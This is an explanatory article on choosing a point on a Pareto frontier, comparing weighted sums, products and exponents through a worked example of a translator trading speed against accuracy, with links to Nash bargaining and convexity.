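# Pareto frontiers and the choice of a single point: weighted sums, products and logarithms

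## What is a Pareto frontier, and why does it leave the choice open?

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of choices judged by more than one measure. A car buyer, for example, may want both comfort and a low price. Usually no single option is best on every measure. The Pareto frontier is the set of options for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who developed the idea in 1896, although Francis Edgeworth had published the definition in 1881 (Miettinen, *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, 1994).

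A frontier usually contains many options, often infinitely many, and someone has to choose one. A common method is to combine the measures into a single number and choose the option where it is highest. One way to combine them is to add them, with a weight on each, and another is to multiply them. The two generally lead to different points.

### The translator's options

Suppose a translator can work at any speed from 0 to 10 pages per hour. Working with full care at x pages per hour, the translator gets an accuracy score of y = 100 − x², which is 75 at 5 pages per hour, 36 at 8, and 0 at 10. Speed and accuracy are both objectives, which are quantities the chooser wants to be larger. Here the chooser is a client who sets the pace.

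The translator can also do worse than the formula. Skipping the proofreading at 5 pages per hour might lower the score to 60. The feasible set is the set of all pairs of objective values that the available options can produce, so here it contains every pair with x between 0 and 10 and y between 0 and 100 − x². On a graph with speed on the horizontal axis, it is the region under a curve that falls from (0, 100) to (10, 0).

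One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. For example, (5, 75) dominates (5, 60) because the speed is the same and the accuracy is 15 points higher. The pair (6, 64) also dominates (5, 60) because it is better on both objectives.

The point (8, 36) is three pages per hour faster than (5, 75) but 39 points less accurate, so neither dominates the other. Miettinen makes the same point by noting that (3, 3) is more than (1, 1), but it is unclear how to compare (1, 3) with (3, 1). Dominance is what mathematicians call a partial order. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, but many pairs have no ranking. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) builds its account of dominance on this kind of ordering.

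The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates. Here it is the whole curve, including both ends, because any step along the curve that raises speed lowers accuracy. Any pair below the curve is dominated, because the translator could be more accurate at the same speed.

A point on the frontier is not necessarily better than every point off it. The pair (10, 0) is on the frontier and (5, 60) is not, yet almost any client would rather have five decent pages than ten worthless ones. This is possible because (10, 0) does not dominate (5, 60). A client who likes (5, 60) can still always find something better on the frontier, such as (6, 64).

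All of this assumes that more is always better. Miettinen quotes a 1985 paper by Rosenthal as saying that, on that assumption, "a rational decision maker would never deliberately select a dominated point". In Rosenthal's own exception, which Miettinen also gives, people who enjoy a forest usually want more deer in it, until there are enough deer to eat all the undergrowth. Beyond that point a larger herd is no longer better, so whoever draws the frontier should first replace the objective, for example with closeness to the best herd size.

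### Two meanings of "neither dominates"

When people say that neither speed nor accuracy dominates, they often mean that neither objective has absolute priority, which is different from the relation between (5, 75) and (8, 36). If accuracy had absolute priority, no gain in speed could make up for even the smallest loss of accuracy, and speed would only break ties.

Whether one option dominates another depends only on their speeds and accuracies, so the frontier is the same curve whichever objective the client puts first. Giving one objective absolute priority would settle the choice. A client who gives accuracy absolute priority has to take (0, 100), a perfect score at a speed of zero. That client must refuse even (0.1, 99.99), which adds a page every ten hours and lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a point. Absolute priority for speed leads to (10, 0), at the other end of the frontier.

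Few clients want either end of the frontier, so few really give one objective absolute priority, even if they say that accuracy comes first.

Giving up strict priority means only that some gain in one objective can make up for some loss in the other. It doesn't set the rate of exchange or imply that the two objectives count equally.

### Slope and elasticity

The frontier has a rate of exchange of its own, which is a matter of what the translator can do and not of what the client wants. The slope is the change in y for one more unit of x. For y = 100 − x² the slope is −2x, so at 5 pages per hour it is −10: going faster costs accuracy at a rate of ten points per extra page. (The full step from 5 to 6 pages costs 11 points, from 75 to 64, because the curve gets steeper on the way. The slope is exact only in the limit of very small steps.)

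The elasticity of the frontier gives the same trade in percentages. It is the percentage change in y for a one per cent rise in x, and it follows from the slope:

elasticity = slope × x / y

At x = 5 that is −10 × 5 / 75, or −2/3. We can check this by raising the speed by one per cent, to 5.05 pages per hour. The score drops from 75 to about 74.5, a loss of two-thirds of one per cent.

| Speed x | Accuracy y | Slope | Elasticity |
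|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | −4 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 75 | −10 | −0.67 |
| 8 | 36 | −16 | −3.56 |

Between 2 and 8 pages per hour, the slope becomes four times as steep, but the elasticity grows more than fortyfold. The elasticity grows more because, at 8 pages per hour, a one per cent increase in speed is a larger step and each point lost is a larger share of a lower score.

The slope depends on the units. If the client counts pages per eight-hour day, 5 pages per hour becomes 40 per day and the slope at that point becomes −1.25. The elasticity is still −2/3, because percentages have no units. Neither number is enough to decide whether the trade is worth making.

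### Convex sets, and what mixing can do

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The translator's set is convex. Its frontier starts almost flat at (0, 100) and falls more and more steeply to (10, 0), so it bulges up and to the right. The straight line between these two ends passes through (5, 50), well below the frontier at (5, 75), and stays inside the set. The same is true of the line between any other two points in the set.

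For the second picture, imagine a translator who loses concentration as soon as they start to hurry, with y = (10 − x)². The ends are the same, but the curve now falls steeply at first and then flattens, bending towards the point where both objectives are zero. At 5 pages per hour the score is only 25. The straight line between the ends still passes through (5, 50), but that point is now outside the set, so the set is not convex.

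Every point on the sagging curve is still on the Pareto frontier, because more speed still means less accuracy. But convexity affects which of those points a given formula can pick.

The terms "convex" and "non-convex" get confusing in the literature because much of it deals with costs to minimise. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) tests several formulas on the frontier c₂ = 1 − 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₁². That curve bulges away from zero, like the first translator's. But c₁ and c₂ are costs, so the feasible points lie on the side of the curve away from zero and form a non-convex set. Checking whether the feasible set is convex is therefore safer than checking which way the curve bends.

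A chooser can sometimes fill in a sagging frontier by mixing options. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed a convex set of outcomes for two bargainers because a lottery between two available outcomes is itself available. Depending on the probabilities, the lottery's expected result can be any point on the line between them. Suppose the hurried translator tosses a coin each morning between (2, 64) and (8, 4). The expected result is (5, 34), nine points better than a steady 5 pages per hour, so (5, 25) is no longer on the frontier once such lotteries are available. The first translator gains nothing this way, because a coin toss between (2, 96) and (8, 36) averages (5, 66), and the steady pace gives 75.

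Nash's argument works because his axes show utilities, numbers for how much each bargainer wants an outcome. Utilities are defined so that the value of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. Accuracy scores aren't built that way. A client with an even chance of a day at 64 or a day at 4 never gets a day at the average, 34, and may well mind.

Mixing by time avoids the gamble. The hurried translator could spend half of each day at 2 pages per hour and half at 8, for an average speed of 5. The average accuracy is 34 if the client averages over hours. If the client averages over pages, it is 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 4 = 16, because four-fifths of the pages come from the fast half of the day. That is worse than the 25 of the steady pace. Mixing fills in the set only if both objectives average in the proportions of the mix. Some choices, such as where to build a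 single bridge, can't be mixed by time at all.

### From a frontier to a single point

A scalarisation is a formula that turns the two objective values into one number, which the chooser then maximises. If raising either objective while holding the other fixed always increases that number, then any point that maximises it is on the Pareto frontier.

1. Let P be a feasible pair with the highest number, and suppose that some feasible pair Q dominates P.
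2. Then Q is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, so its number is higher than P's, which is impossible.

*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) states the result for any number of objectives and calls it well known.

The word "strictly" matters because a weight of zero can let a point off the frontier tie for first place. If the translator's software tops out at 8 pages per hour and the client maximises speed alone, with a weight of zero on accuracy, then (8, 36) and (8, 0) tie, even though (8, 0) gives up accuracy without gaining speed. Emmerich and Deutz allow some weights to be zero in their version for weighted sums, but the last step of their proof needs every weight to be positive. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, require positive weights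 from the start.

The product xy has a milder form of the same problem, since it is zero whenever speed is zero, whatever the accuracy. This is harmless here because the highest available product is above zero, so both of its factors are positive. When both factors are positive, raising either one strictly increases the product, so no available pair can dominate the one with the highest product. Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization*, prove a version of the theorem that covers this case.

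The proof gives no reason to favour one formula over another if both strictly rise in both objectives. For example, 10x + y is 125 at (5, 75) and 116 at (8, 36), while 16x + y is 155 and 164 at the same points. Maximising either formula leads to the frontier, but they rank these two options in opposite orders. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weak argument for choosing a particular formula, because the alternatives also give Pareto-efficient results.

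Pareto efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine which trade-off to choose. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, describe how neoclassical economists valued the Pareto principle for being uncontroversial, yet had to accept that it was not a sufficient test of the best outcome for society, since infinitely many allocations pass it. Frommann makes a similar point about engineering, where anyone who needs a single design also needs an explicit formula or some equivalent model of preferences. Miettinen adds that the objectives don't contain the information needed to choose, so it has to come from a decision maker.

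That person can supply it at different times. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish three kinds of method. In the first, the decision maker states preferences in advance, for example as weights. The second lays out the frontier and then lets the decision maker choose, and the third goes back and forth between the two. Miettinen thinks it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, for people to write down the formula behind their own preferences, which makes it difficult to state everything in advance. Someone who did manage it might doubt the formula after seeing the single answer it gave, and want to look at the alternatives. A client who can see the translator's curve can start with the smaller question of whether, at 5 pages per hour, going faster is worth losing ten points of accuracy for each extra page.

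## Which point does a weighted sum pick, and which can it never pick?

A weighted sum fixes the client's trade-off between speed and accuracy in advance. The formula is ax + by, where x is speed, y is accuracy, and a and b are their weights, so an extra page per hour is worth a/b points of accuracy at every speed. A client who sets a = 10 and b = 1 values an extra page per hour at ten points of accuracy, whether the translator is doing two pages an hour or nine. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, credits the method to Zadeh, who published it in 1963.

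### Where the line last touches

All pairs with the same total ax + by lie on a straight line of slope −a/b. Raising the total moves the line up and to the right without tilting it. The highest total belongs to the last line that still touches the feasible set, and the formula picks the point where they touch. *Optimization Toolbox* (2005), a guide to the MATLAB software, explains the method with a similar picture, in which the weights set the slope of a line and the slope determines where it touches the feasible set.

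At a smooth point between the two ends of the frontier, the line and the frontier must have the same slope. Take 16x + y. At 5 pages per hour, going faster costs accuracy at a rate of ten points per page and each page is worth sixteen, so the translator should speed up. At 9 pages per hour the cost is eighteen points per page, so the translator should slow down. Gain and cost balance at 8, where the frontier's slope is −16. For any weights the condition is −2x = −a/b, which gives

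x = a / (2b)

as long as that is no more than 10. If a/b is 20 or higher, the formula picks (10, 0).

Equal weights give a silly answer here. The sum x + y is highest at (0.5, 99.75), where the translator finishes one page every two hours. The total there is 100.25, compared with 80 at (5, 75). By maximizing x + y, the client values one extra page per hour the same as one extra point of accuracy, probably without meaning to.

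### Weights are exchange rates

Suppose the client now scores accuracy out of 10 instead of 100. The translator hasn't changed, but equal weights now pick 5 pages per hour, with an accuracy of 7.5, or 75 on the old scale. This is because a page per hour is still worth one point of accuracy, but each point now equals ten old ones. Changing the unit of speed has a similar effect.

| Unit of speed | Accuracy scored out of | Pages per hour picked by equal weights | Accuracy on the old scale |
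|---|---|---|---|
| pages per hour | 100 | 0.5 | 99.75 |
| pages per eight-hour day | 100 | 4 | 84 |
| pages per hour | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| pages per eight-hour day | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Equal weights can select almost anything from near-perfect work to worthless work, depending on the units. To keep the same choice after a change of units, the client has to adjust the weights. If accuracy is scored out of 10 instead of 100, its weight must be ten times as large.

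This is why it is a mistake to read a weight only as the importance of its objective. The reading is common, and *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) describes each weight as denoting its objective's "relative importance". The MATLAB guide, by contrast, warns that weights don't necessarily correspond to importance directly. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on finding errors in optimisation models written by language models, lists confusing importance weights with unit-conversion coefficients as a modelling error. Its example is a factory schedule that minimises a weighted sum of production cost and carbon emissions. If the planner switches from tonnes of carbon to kilograms without changing the weights, emissions count a thousand times as much.

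A common remedy is to rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1. For the translator, that means maximising x/10 + y/100, which picks (5, 75) whatever the original units were. But the answer now depends on the range. If the translator's software tops out at 8 pages per hour and the client rescales speed to x/8, equal weights pick about (6.25, 61). The chosen speed rises even though the client wasn't going to use any of the speeds that were removed.

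The client can fix this by asking how much a rise from 0 to 10 pages per hour is worth compared with a rise from 0 to 100 in accuracy, instead of asking which objective matters more. If the two rises are worth the same, and value is proportional to speed, a rise from 0 to 8 pages per hour is worth 0.8 as much. Multiplying the weight on x/8 by 0.8 therefore brings the choice back to (5, 75). Weights can sensibly be read as importance once importance refers to particular amounts of each objective, which makes it an exchange rate again.

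### What convexity guarantees

On the first translator's frontier, a client can reach any speed above zero by choosing the right ratio. A ratio of 6 gives (3, 91), and a ratio of 16 gives (8, 36). More generally, if the feasible set is convex and closed (it contains its boundary), every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum whose weights are zero or positive. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) state this theorem in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* for the utilities of any number of people, and call it well known.

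The reason is easiest to see with two objectives. The pairs that beat a frontier point P on both objectives fill the quadrant above and to the right of P, and none is feasible. The quadrant and the feasible set are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through P can separate them. An upward-sloping line would cut through the quadrant, so the separating line must slope downwards, be level or be vertical. The corresponding weights are therefore zero or positive. The whole feasible set lies on the other side of the line from the quadrant, so no feasible pair has a higher weighted sum than P.

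Whether a weight can be zero matters at the end (0, 100). The frontier is level there, so only a level line touches it, and a level line means a = 0. With any positive weight on speed, the formula picks x = a/(2b), which is more than zero. Near this end, a small increase in speed reduces accuracy so little that a client who cares about speed at all will accept it. Positive weights can still pick points as close to (0, 100) as the client likes. For example, a ratio a/b of 0.02 picks (0.01, 99.9999). Che and colleagues cite a 1953 theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that, on a closed convex set, every frontier point is a limit of points that positive weights pick. At the other end, every ratio of 20 or more picks (10, 0) itself.

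Setting a weight to zero can bring back the ties from the previous section. For example, a translator might score 100 for accuracy at speeds up to 2 pages per hour and lose (x − 2)² points at any higher speed x. The frontier starts at (2, 100). Maximising accuracy alone leaves all speeds from 0 to 2 tied, while any positive weight on speed moves the choice past 2. Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. The client first maximises accuracy alone, then maximises a sum with positive weights among the tied options, and gets (2, 100). They prove that on a closed convex set this procedure can reach every frontier point and no others, with at most as many rounds as there are objectives.

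A frontier point is supported if some weighted sum with positive weights picks it, and unsupported otherwise. By this definition (0, 100) is unsupported, although positive weights can pick points arbitrarily close to it. Other frontiers have unsupported points that no sequence of picked points approaches.

### The sagging frontier

The hurried translator's accuracy at x pages per hour is y = (10 − x)². A client wants 3 pages per hour at an accuracy of 49 and looks for weights that make the weighted sum pick (3, 49).

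- To do at least as well as (0, 100), the point needs 3a + 49b ≥ 100b, so a/b must be at least 17.
- To do at least as well as (10, 0), it needs 3a + 49b ≥ 10a, so a/b must be at most 7.

For a weighted sum to pick a point at a speed x strictly between 0 and 10, the ratio a/b must be at least 20 − x and at most 10 − x. No ratio satisfies both requirements, because the lower bound is always 10 more than the upper bound. So weighted sums can't pick any point between the ends.

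A weighted sum picks (0, 100) for ratios below 10 and (10, 0) for ratios above 10, and the two ends tie at exactly 10. A client who raises the ratio from 9.9 to 10.1, a change of two per cent, goes from perfect accuracy and no pages to ten pages an hour at zero accuracy, with nothing in between.

The tangency rule fails here. At a ratio of 10, the line has the same slope as the frontier at (5, 25), but the total there is 75, the lowest on the frontier, while both ends have a total of 100. The rule is reliable for finding the best point only when the feasible set is convex.

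*The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) gives a general proof using the convex hull of the feasible set, the smallest convex set that contains it. A weighted sum has the same maximum over the hull as over the original set, because a mixture of options can't have a higher total than the best option in it. In the hurried translator's case, the hull includes the straight line between the two ends. The point (3, 70) on that line has a higher total than (3, 49) for any positive weights. Because (3, 70) is a mixture of the two ends, at least one end has a total at least as high, so the weighted sum never picks (3, 49).

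The paper is about scheduling computing work for drones, where this problem arises in practice. Some of the scheduler's choices are discrete, and the power a drone needs to fly doesn't rise steadily with speed, so the feasible set isn't convex. The same problem often occurs with short lists of options. Suppose three translators score (2, 90), (5, 60) and (9, 30), with higher being better on both scores. None dominates another, but a client who ranks them by a weighted sum will never choose the middle one. To match the first translator, the middle one needs the first score's weight to be at least 10 times the second's, and to match the third, it needs that ratio to be at most 7.5.

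### "Convex" can mean the opposite

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, argue geometrically that weighted sums reach all parts of the frontier only when the Pareto curve is convex. Their condition applies when objectives are minimised. The hurried translator's objectives are maximised, so that curve can be convex in the usual sense and weighted sums will still pick only its ends.

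If x and y on the hurried translator's curve were costs, with everything above the curve feasible, the client would want the lowest total. At a ratio of 10, that total is 75, at (5, 25). The point that was worst before is now the best, and the client can reach every point between the ends by changing the weights. The first translator's curve has the bad shape for costs, because a weighted sum of costs on it is always lowest at one of the ends.

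De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, avoid the confusion by combining the frontier with every pair that is at least as bad as some point on it on both objectives. They call the frontier convex if the combined set is convex. They minimize both objectives, so "worse" means higher. For the translators "worse" means lower, and with that change the first translator's frontier is convex but the hurried translator's is not.

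### A gap between two good methods

A frontier that sags along only part of its length can still have points that a weighted sum never picks. De Weer and colleagues study topology optimisation, which uses a computer to work out where to put material in a structure such as a bridge. They found that the frontier consists of pieces of several local frontiers. The combined frontier can therefore be non-convex, or even break into separate parts, although their field often reports smooth convex frontiers.

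Suppose the first translator can either translate from scratch, with y = 100 − x², or revise a colleague's rough draft, with y = 88 − x²/4. Revising is less accurate at low speeds but loses accuracy more slowly as speed rises. The two curves cross at (4, 84), so the frontier follows the first method up to 4 pages per hour and the second after that. Each method's set is convex, but the two sets together have a dent where the curves meet.

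A line of slope −4 touches the first curve at (2, 96) and the second at (8, 72), and passes above every point in between. As the ratio a/b rises past 4, the choice jumps from 2 pages per hour to 8. Many clients would be happy with (4, 84) or (5, 81.75), but neither point can be chosen with any weights.

A weighted sum can still lead to an unsupported point when the software finds only a local optimum, a point that beats its neighbours but perhaps not everything else. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) notes that weighted sums can approximate unsupported stretches of the frontier in this way. With 6x + y, a program that starts from the first method and makes small improvements stops at (3, 91), where the total is 109. The true maximum is 124, at 12 pages per hour with the second method. The point (3, 91) is on the frontier,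 but the program finds it only because it fails to maximise the sum. Which point it finds depends on where it starts as well as on the weights.

### Evenly spaced weights

Someone who wants to see the whole frontier might plot the solutions for a series of evenly spaced weights. In a 2010 MIT lecture, de Weck and Willcox warn that these solutions aren't always evenly spread. The spread is uneven even on the first translator's convex set. If speed has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum picks these speeds:

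| Weight w on speed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per hour, original units | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.5 |
| Pages per hour, both objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 2.14 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

In the original units, all five points have speeds below 5. The faster half of the frontier corresponds to weights between about 0.91 and 0.95, so weights spaced 0.1 apart skip it. Rescaling helps, but the gaps still grow with speed, and the last two weights pick the same endpoint of the frontier.

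This happens because a weight fixes the frontier's slope at the chosen point, not the point's position. Along a nearly straight stretch of the frontier, the slope hardly changes, so a small change of weight moves the chosen point from one end of the stretch to the other. Around a sharp bend, many different weights pick almost the same point. In numerical experiments, De Weer and colleagues found that weighted sums produced both clusters and gaps, depending on the frontier's shape. An empty stretch in a plot of weighted-sum solutions may therefore contain unsupported points, or supported ones that the chosen weights missed.

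### One answer for almost every ratio

A straight frontier is the extreme case. If the hurried translator's client accepts lotteries and cares only about the averages, the frontier becomes the line y = 100 − 10x. Any ratio below 10 picks (0, 100), any ratio above 10 picks (10, 0), and at exactly 10 every point ties. All the points are supported, but no weighted sum singles out a point between the ends.

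Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that ties of this kind are rare. With two objectives, a weighted sum can have best options with different pairs of values at no more than countably many ratios of the weights, meaning that those ratios can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At every other ratio, all the best options have the same pair of values, though the options themselves can differ. For example, the translator might get the same speed and accuracy at either of two desks. The theorem doesn't require the feasible set to be convex. With more than two objectives, all the best options have the same values for almost every choice of positive weights.

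For two objectives, the result on ties also follows from an elementary argument.

1. Raising the ratio never lowers the chosen speed. Suppose P is a best pair at ratio r and Q is a best pair at a higher ratio s. Then P's total is at least Q's at r, and Q's is at least P's at s. Adding the two inequalities gives (s − r) × (Q's speed − P's speed) ≥ 0, so Q is at least as fast as P.
2. If two different pairs tie, their speeds differ, because equal speeds and equal totals would mean equal accuracies. So each tie spans an interval of speeds.
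3. By step 1, the intervals for two different ratios can't overlap, though they may share an endpoint. Each interval therefore has a fraction inside it that lies inside no other, and there are only countably many fractions.

The hurried translator has one such interval, from 0 to 10 pages per hour at a ratio of 10. The translator with two methods also has one, from 2 to 8 at a ratio of 4. The first translator, who works only from scratch, has none.

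Klemenc and Scagliotti themselves stress that the theorem is about whether the answer is unique, not about which points a weighted sum can reach. On the straight frontier, only the one exceptional ratio can pick a point between the ends, and they point out that missing that ratio can matter in computation. For the hurried translator without lotteries, every ratio except 10 has a unique answer, which is always either perfect quality at zero pages an hour or ten pages an hour of unusable translation.

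## Which point does a product pick?

Under a weighted sum, an extra page per hour is worth the same number of accuracy points at every speed. Under the product xy, it is worth y/x points, because one more page per hour adds y to the product and one more point of accuracy adds x. An extra page is therefore worth 15 points at (5, 75) but only 4.5 at (8, 36), because the translator is faster and less accurate there.

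The slope of the frontier gives the rate at which going faster loses points, which is ten per page at 5 pages per hour and sixteen at 8. A client who maximises the product should therefore ask for more speed at 5 and less at 8. The worth of extra speed equals this loss when y/x = 2x. Substituting y = 100 − x² gives 3x² = 100, so the product is largest at x = 5.77 and y = 66.7, where it is about 385, compared with 375 at (5, 75) and 288 at (8, 36).

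### One per cent for one per cent

The condition is simpler in percentages. If speed changes by a small fraction dx/x and accuracy by a small fraction dy/y, the product changes by almost exactly the sum of the two fractions. As long as a step makes that sum positive, the client should take it. So at a maximum between the ends of a smooth frontier,

dx/x + dy/y = 0

At the point with the highest product, a very small percentage increase in speed lowers accuracy by the same percentage, which means the elasticity of the frontier is −1. The translator's elasticity passes −1 at 5.77 pages per hour.

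The same condition applies when the two objectives belong to two people. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, considers two people dividing a pie to maximise the product of their utilities. At the division that maximises this product, the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both. Moving a very small amount of pie from one person to the other would therefore raise one person's utility by the same percentage as it lowered the other's.

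Near either end of the frontier, one objective is so small that a modest gain is a large percentage of it, while the other loses only a small percentage. A translator who goes from 1 page per hour to 2 doubles the speed and loses 3 of 99 accuracy points. At the other end, slowing from 9.9 pages per hour to 9.8 reduces the speed by one per cent and almost doubles the accuracy, from 1.99 to 3.96. Both changes increase the product, so its maximum lies further from the ends. At the ends themselves the product is zero, so the maximum is never there.

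Any speed from 5 to 6.5 pages per hour gives a product within three per cent of its maximum, so the client doesn't need to hit 5.77 exactly.

If the translator's software can handle at most 5 pages per hour, the best available point is (5, 75), where the elasticity is still −0.67. The client would like to trade more accuracy for speed but can't. The −1 rule applies only where the client can move both ways along the frontier.

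### Changing the units

Equal weights in a sum picked 0.5, 4, 5 or 10 pages per hour, depending on the units of speed and accuracy. The product picks 5.77 in all four cases. Counting pages per eight-hour day multiplies every option's product by 8, and scoring accuracy out of 10 divides every option's product by 10. Neither changes which option comes first. (Moving the zero of a scale is another matter, and can change the choice.)

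For the same reason, weights in front of the objectives have no effect in a product. Since 3x × 7y is 21xy, a client who puts a 3 on speed and a 7 on accuracy gets the same point as before. To favour one objective, the client has to use exponents.

### The midpoint of the tangent

An elasticity of −1 means that the frontier's slope at the chosen point (x, y) is −y/x. Between that point and the vertical axis, the tangent rises by x × y/x, which is y, so it meets the axis at 2y. Similarly, it meets the horizontal axis at 2x. The chosen point is therefore halfway along the tangent between the axes, and someone with only a drawing of a smooth frontier could find it with a ruler. For the translator, the tangent runs from 133.3 on the accuracy axis to 11.55 on the speed axis.

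The economist Augustin Cournot used a version of this picture in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), where the two quantities are price and the amount sold. The origin, the best point and the point where the tangent meets the horizontal axis form an isosceles triangle. For the translator, the line from the origin to (5.77, 66.7) rises at 11.55 points per page and the tangent falls at the same rate. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) proves an equal-angle rule of this kind for a frontier that is part of a circle.

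A straight frontier is its own tangent, so if it runs from axis to axis, the product picks its midpoint. With lotteries, the hurried translator's frontier is the line y = 100 − 10x, and the product picks (5, 50), which is not the unique maximum of any weighted sum.

Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, uses a nearly straight frontier to show how far apart the two formulas' choices can be. The frontier runs from (0, 1) to (1, ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. The sum x + y is 1 at (0, 1) and 1 + ε at (1, ε), so maximising the sum picks (1, ε) and gives the second person almost nothing. Maximising the product picks a point close to (½, ½). Steinerberger compares the first person, who wins under the sum because of a very slight advantage, to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", someone who gains so much more from resources than others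 do that maximising total utility means sacrificing everyone else.

### Corners and dents

Some frontiers have a corner at the best point, where there is no single slope. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the deal with the highest product of gains, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. The utilities in Nash's table add up to a gain of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack.

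The same table gives the neighbouring corners of the frontier. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 14 for Bill and 4 for Jack. If Jack keeps the knife, they are 6 and 7. The products are 56 and 42, compared with 60 for Nash's deal. With lotteries between these deals, raising Bill's gain by one per cent from Nash's deal would lower Jack's by 1.2 per cent, while lowering Bill's by one per cent would raise Jack's by only 0.8 per cent. The elasticity therefore jumps from −0.8 to −1.2 at Nash's deal, and −1 lies between these values.

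A product can also pick points that no weighted sum can. On the hurried translator's sagging curve, y = (10 − x)², the product is highest at (3.33, 44.4), where the elasticity is −1. Weighted sums picked only the two ends. For the three translators with scores of (2, 90), (5, 60) and (9, 30), the products are 180, 300 and 270, so the product again picks a point that weighted sums can't, the middle one. The level curves of a product are hyperbolas, which bend towards the origin and can touch some sagging frontiers where a straight line can't.

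But when the feasible set isn't convex, the elasticity can pass −1 more than once. Suppose the first translator can use a machine translation tool that doubles the speed and halves the accuracy of any way of working. The new options follow the curve y = 50 − x²/8, where the product has a second peak at (11.55, 33.3). The two peaks tie, with a product of about 385. Between them, the product drops to 324 where the two curves cross, at 7.56 pages per hour.

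If the set is convex and some option has both objectives above zero, only one pair can have the highest product. The midpoint between any two different pairs with the same positive product is also in the set, and its product is higher. Cournot shows that a demand curve of the first translator's shape has only one maximum. He admits that other shapes might have several, but thinks this improbable within the range of prices that matters.

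### The weights hidden in a product

At the chosen point, the product values a page at 11.55 accuracy points. A weighted sum with that ratio of weights picks the same point, since the earlier formula x = a/(2b) gives 5.77. More generally, write x* and y* for the values at the product's point. If the feasible set is convex, the weighted sum

x/x* + y/y*

is highest at that same point, where it equals 2. For the translator the weights 1/x* and 1/y* are about 0.173 and 0.015. The sum is 1.99 at (5, 75) and 1.93 at (8, 36).

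Nash's proof includes the reason:

1. Rescale both axes so that the product's point becomes (1, 1). Its product is now 1 and its sum is 2.
2. Suppose that some feasible pair has a sum above 2. Because the set is convex, the whole line from (1, 1) to that pair is feasible.
3. A short step along the line changes the two values by small amounts that add up to more than zero. Near (1, 1) the product changes by almost the same total, so it rises above 1.
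4. That is impossible, because 1 was the highest product available.

Rachmilevitch credits Lloyd Shapley with a related result from 1969 about rules whose choice doesn't depend on the units. Nash's is the only such rule that always picks a point where the utilities, after some rescaling, are equal and have the largest possible sum. In the translator's case, the rescaling divides speed by 5.77 and accuracy by 66.7.

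A weighted sum can pick the same point as the product, but nobody can write down its weights before finding the point. Guessing the weights and correcting them may not work either. A client who starts with a weight ratio of 10 gets (5, 75), where y/x is 15. Using 15 as the next ratio gives (7.5, 43.75), where y/x is 5.8, and using 5.8 gives (2.9, 91.5), where y/x is 31. The guesses swing further from the right ratio each time.

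The weights also change when the frontier does. Suppose dictation software lets the translator work twice as fast at every level of accuracy, so that y = 100 − x²/4. The product's point moves to (11.55, 66.7), which doubles the speed and keeps the same accuracy, and an extra page an hour is now worth 5.77 points of accuracy. A client who kept the old ratio of 11.55 in a weighted sum would move to (20, 0), which is twenty pages an hour at zero accuracy.

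When the feasible set isn't convex, a weighted sum with the implied weights can fail to pick the product's point, as it does for the hurried translator. *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems* (Qin, Shi and Tan, 2015) describes the general problem. On a convex set, the tangent line separates the product's point from every other feasible pair, but it doesn't always do so on the wider class of sets the paper studies.

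### Exponents

A client who cares more about speed can maximise x^*a* × y with *a* greater than 1. Raising x by 1% raises x^*a* by about *a*%, so it is worth giving up to about *a*% of accuracy in exchange. The maximum is where the elasticity is −*a*. For the translator, that gives x² = 100*a*/(2 + *a*).

| Exponent a on speed | Pages per hour | Accuracy | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 95.2 | −0.1 |
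| 0.5 | 4.47 | 80 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 5.77 | 66.7 | −1 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 50 | −2 |
| 10 | 9.13 | 16.7 | −10 |

An exponent on accuracy works the same way, and only the ratio of the two exponents matters. For example, x²y² ranks the options exactly as xy does, because squaring positive numbers keeps them in order.

Exponents, like weights, are exchange rates, but between percentages. An exponent of a = 2 on speed means that one per cent more speed is worth two per cent of the accuracy, wherever the translator is on the frontier and whatever the units. It also moves the chosen point from the midpoint of the tangent to two-thirds of the way from the accuracy axis to the speed axis.

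In bargaining theory, the exponents often stand for the two sides' bargaining power. Qin and colleagues trace the standard result to a 1977 paper by Ehud Kalai, who dropped Nash's requirement that the two sides be treated alike. If the exponents add to 1 and the two sides are splitting one unit of utility, each side's share equals its exponent, so exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 produce a 70 to 30 split. On a curved frontier, the same exponents can produce quite different shares.

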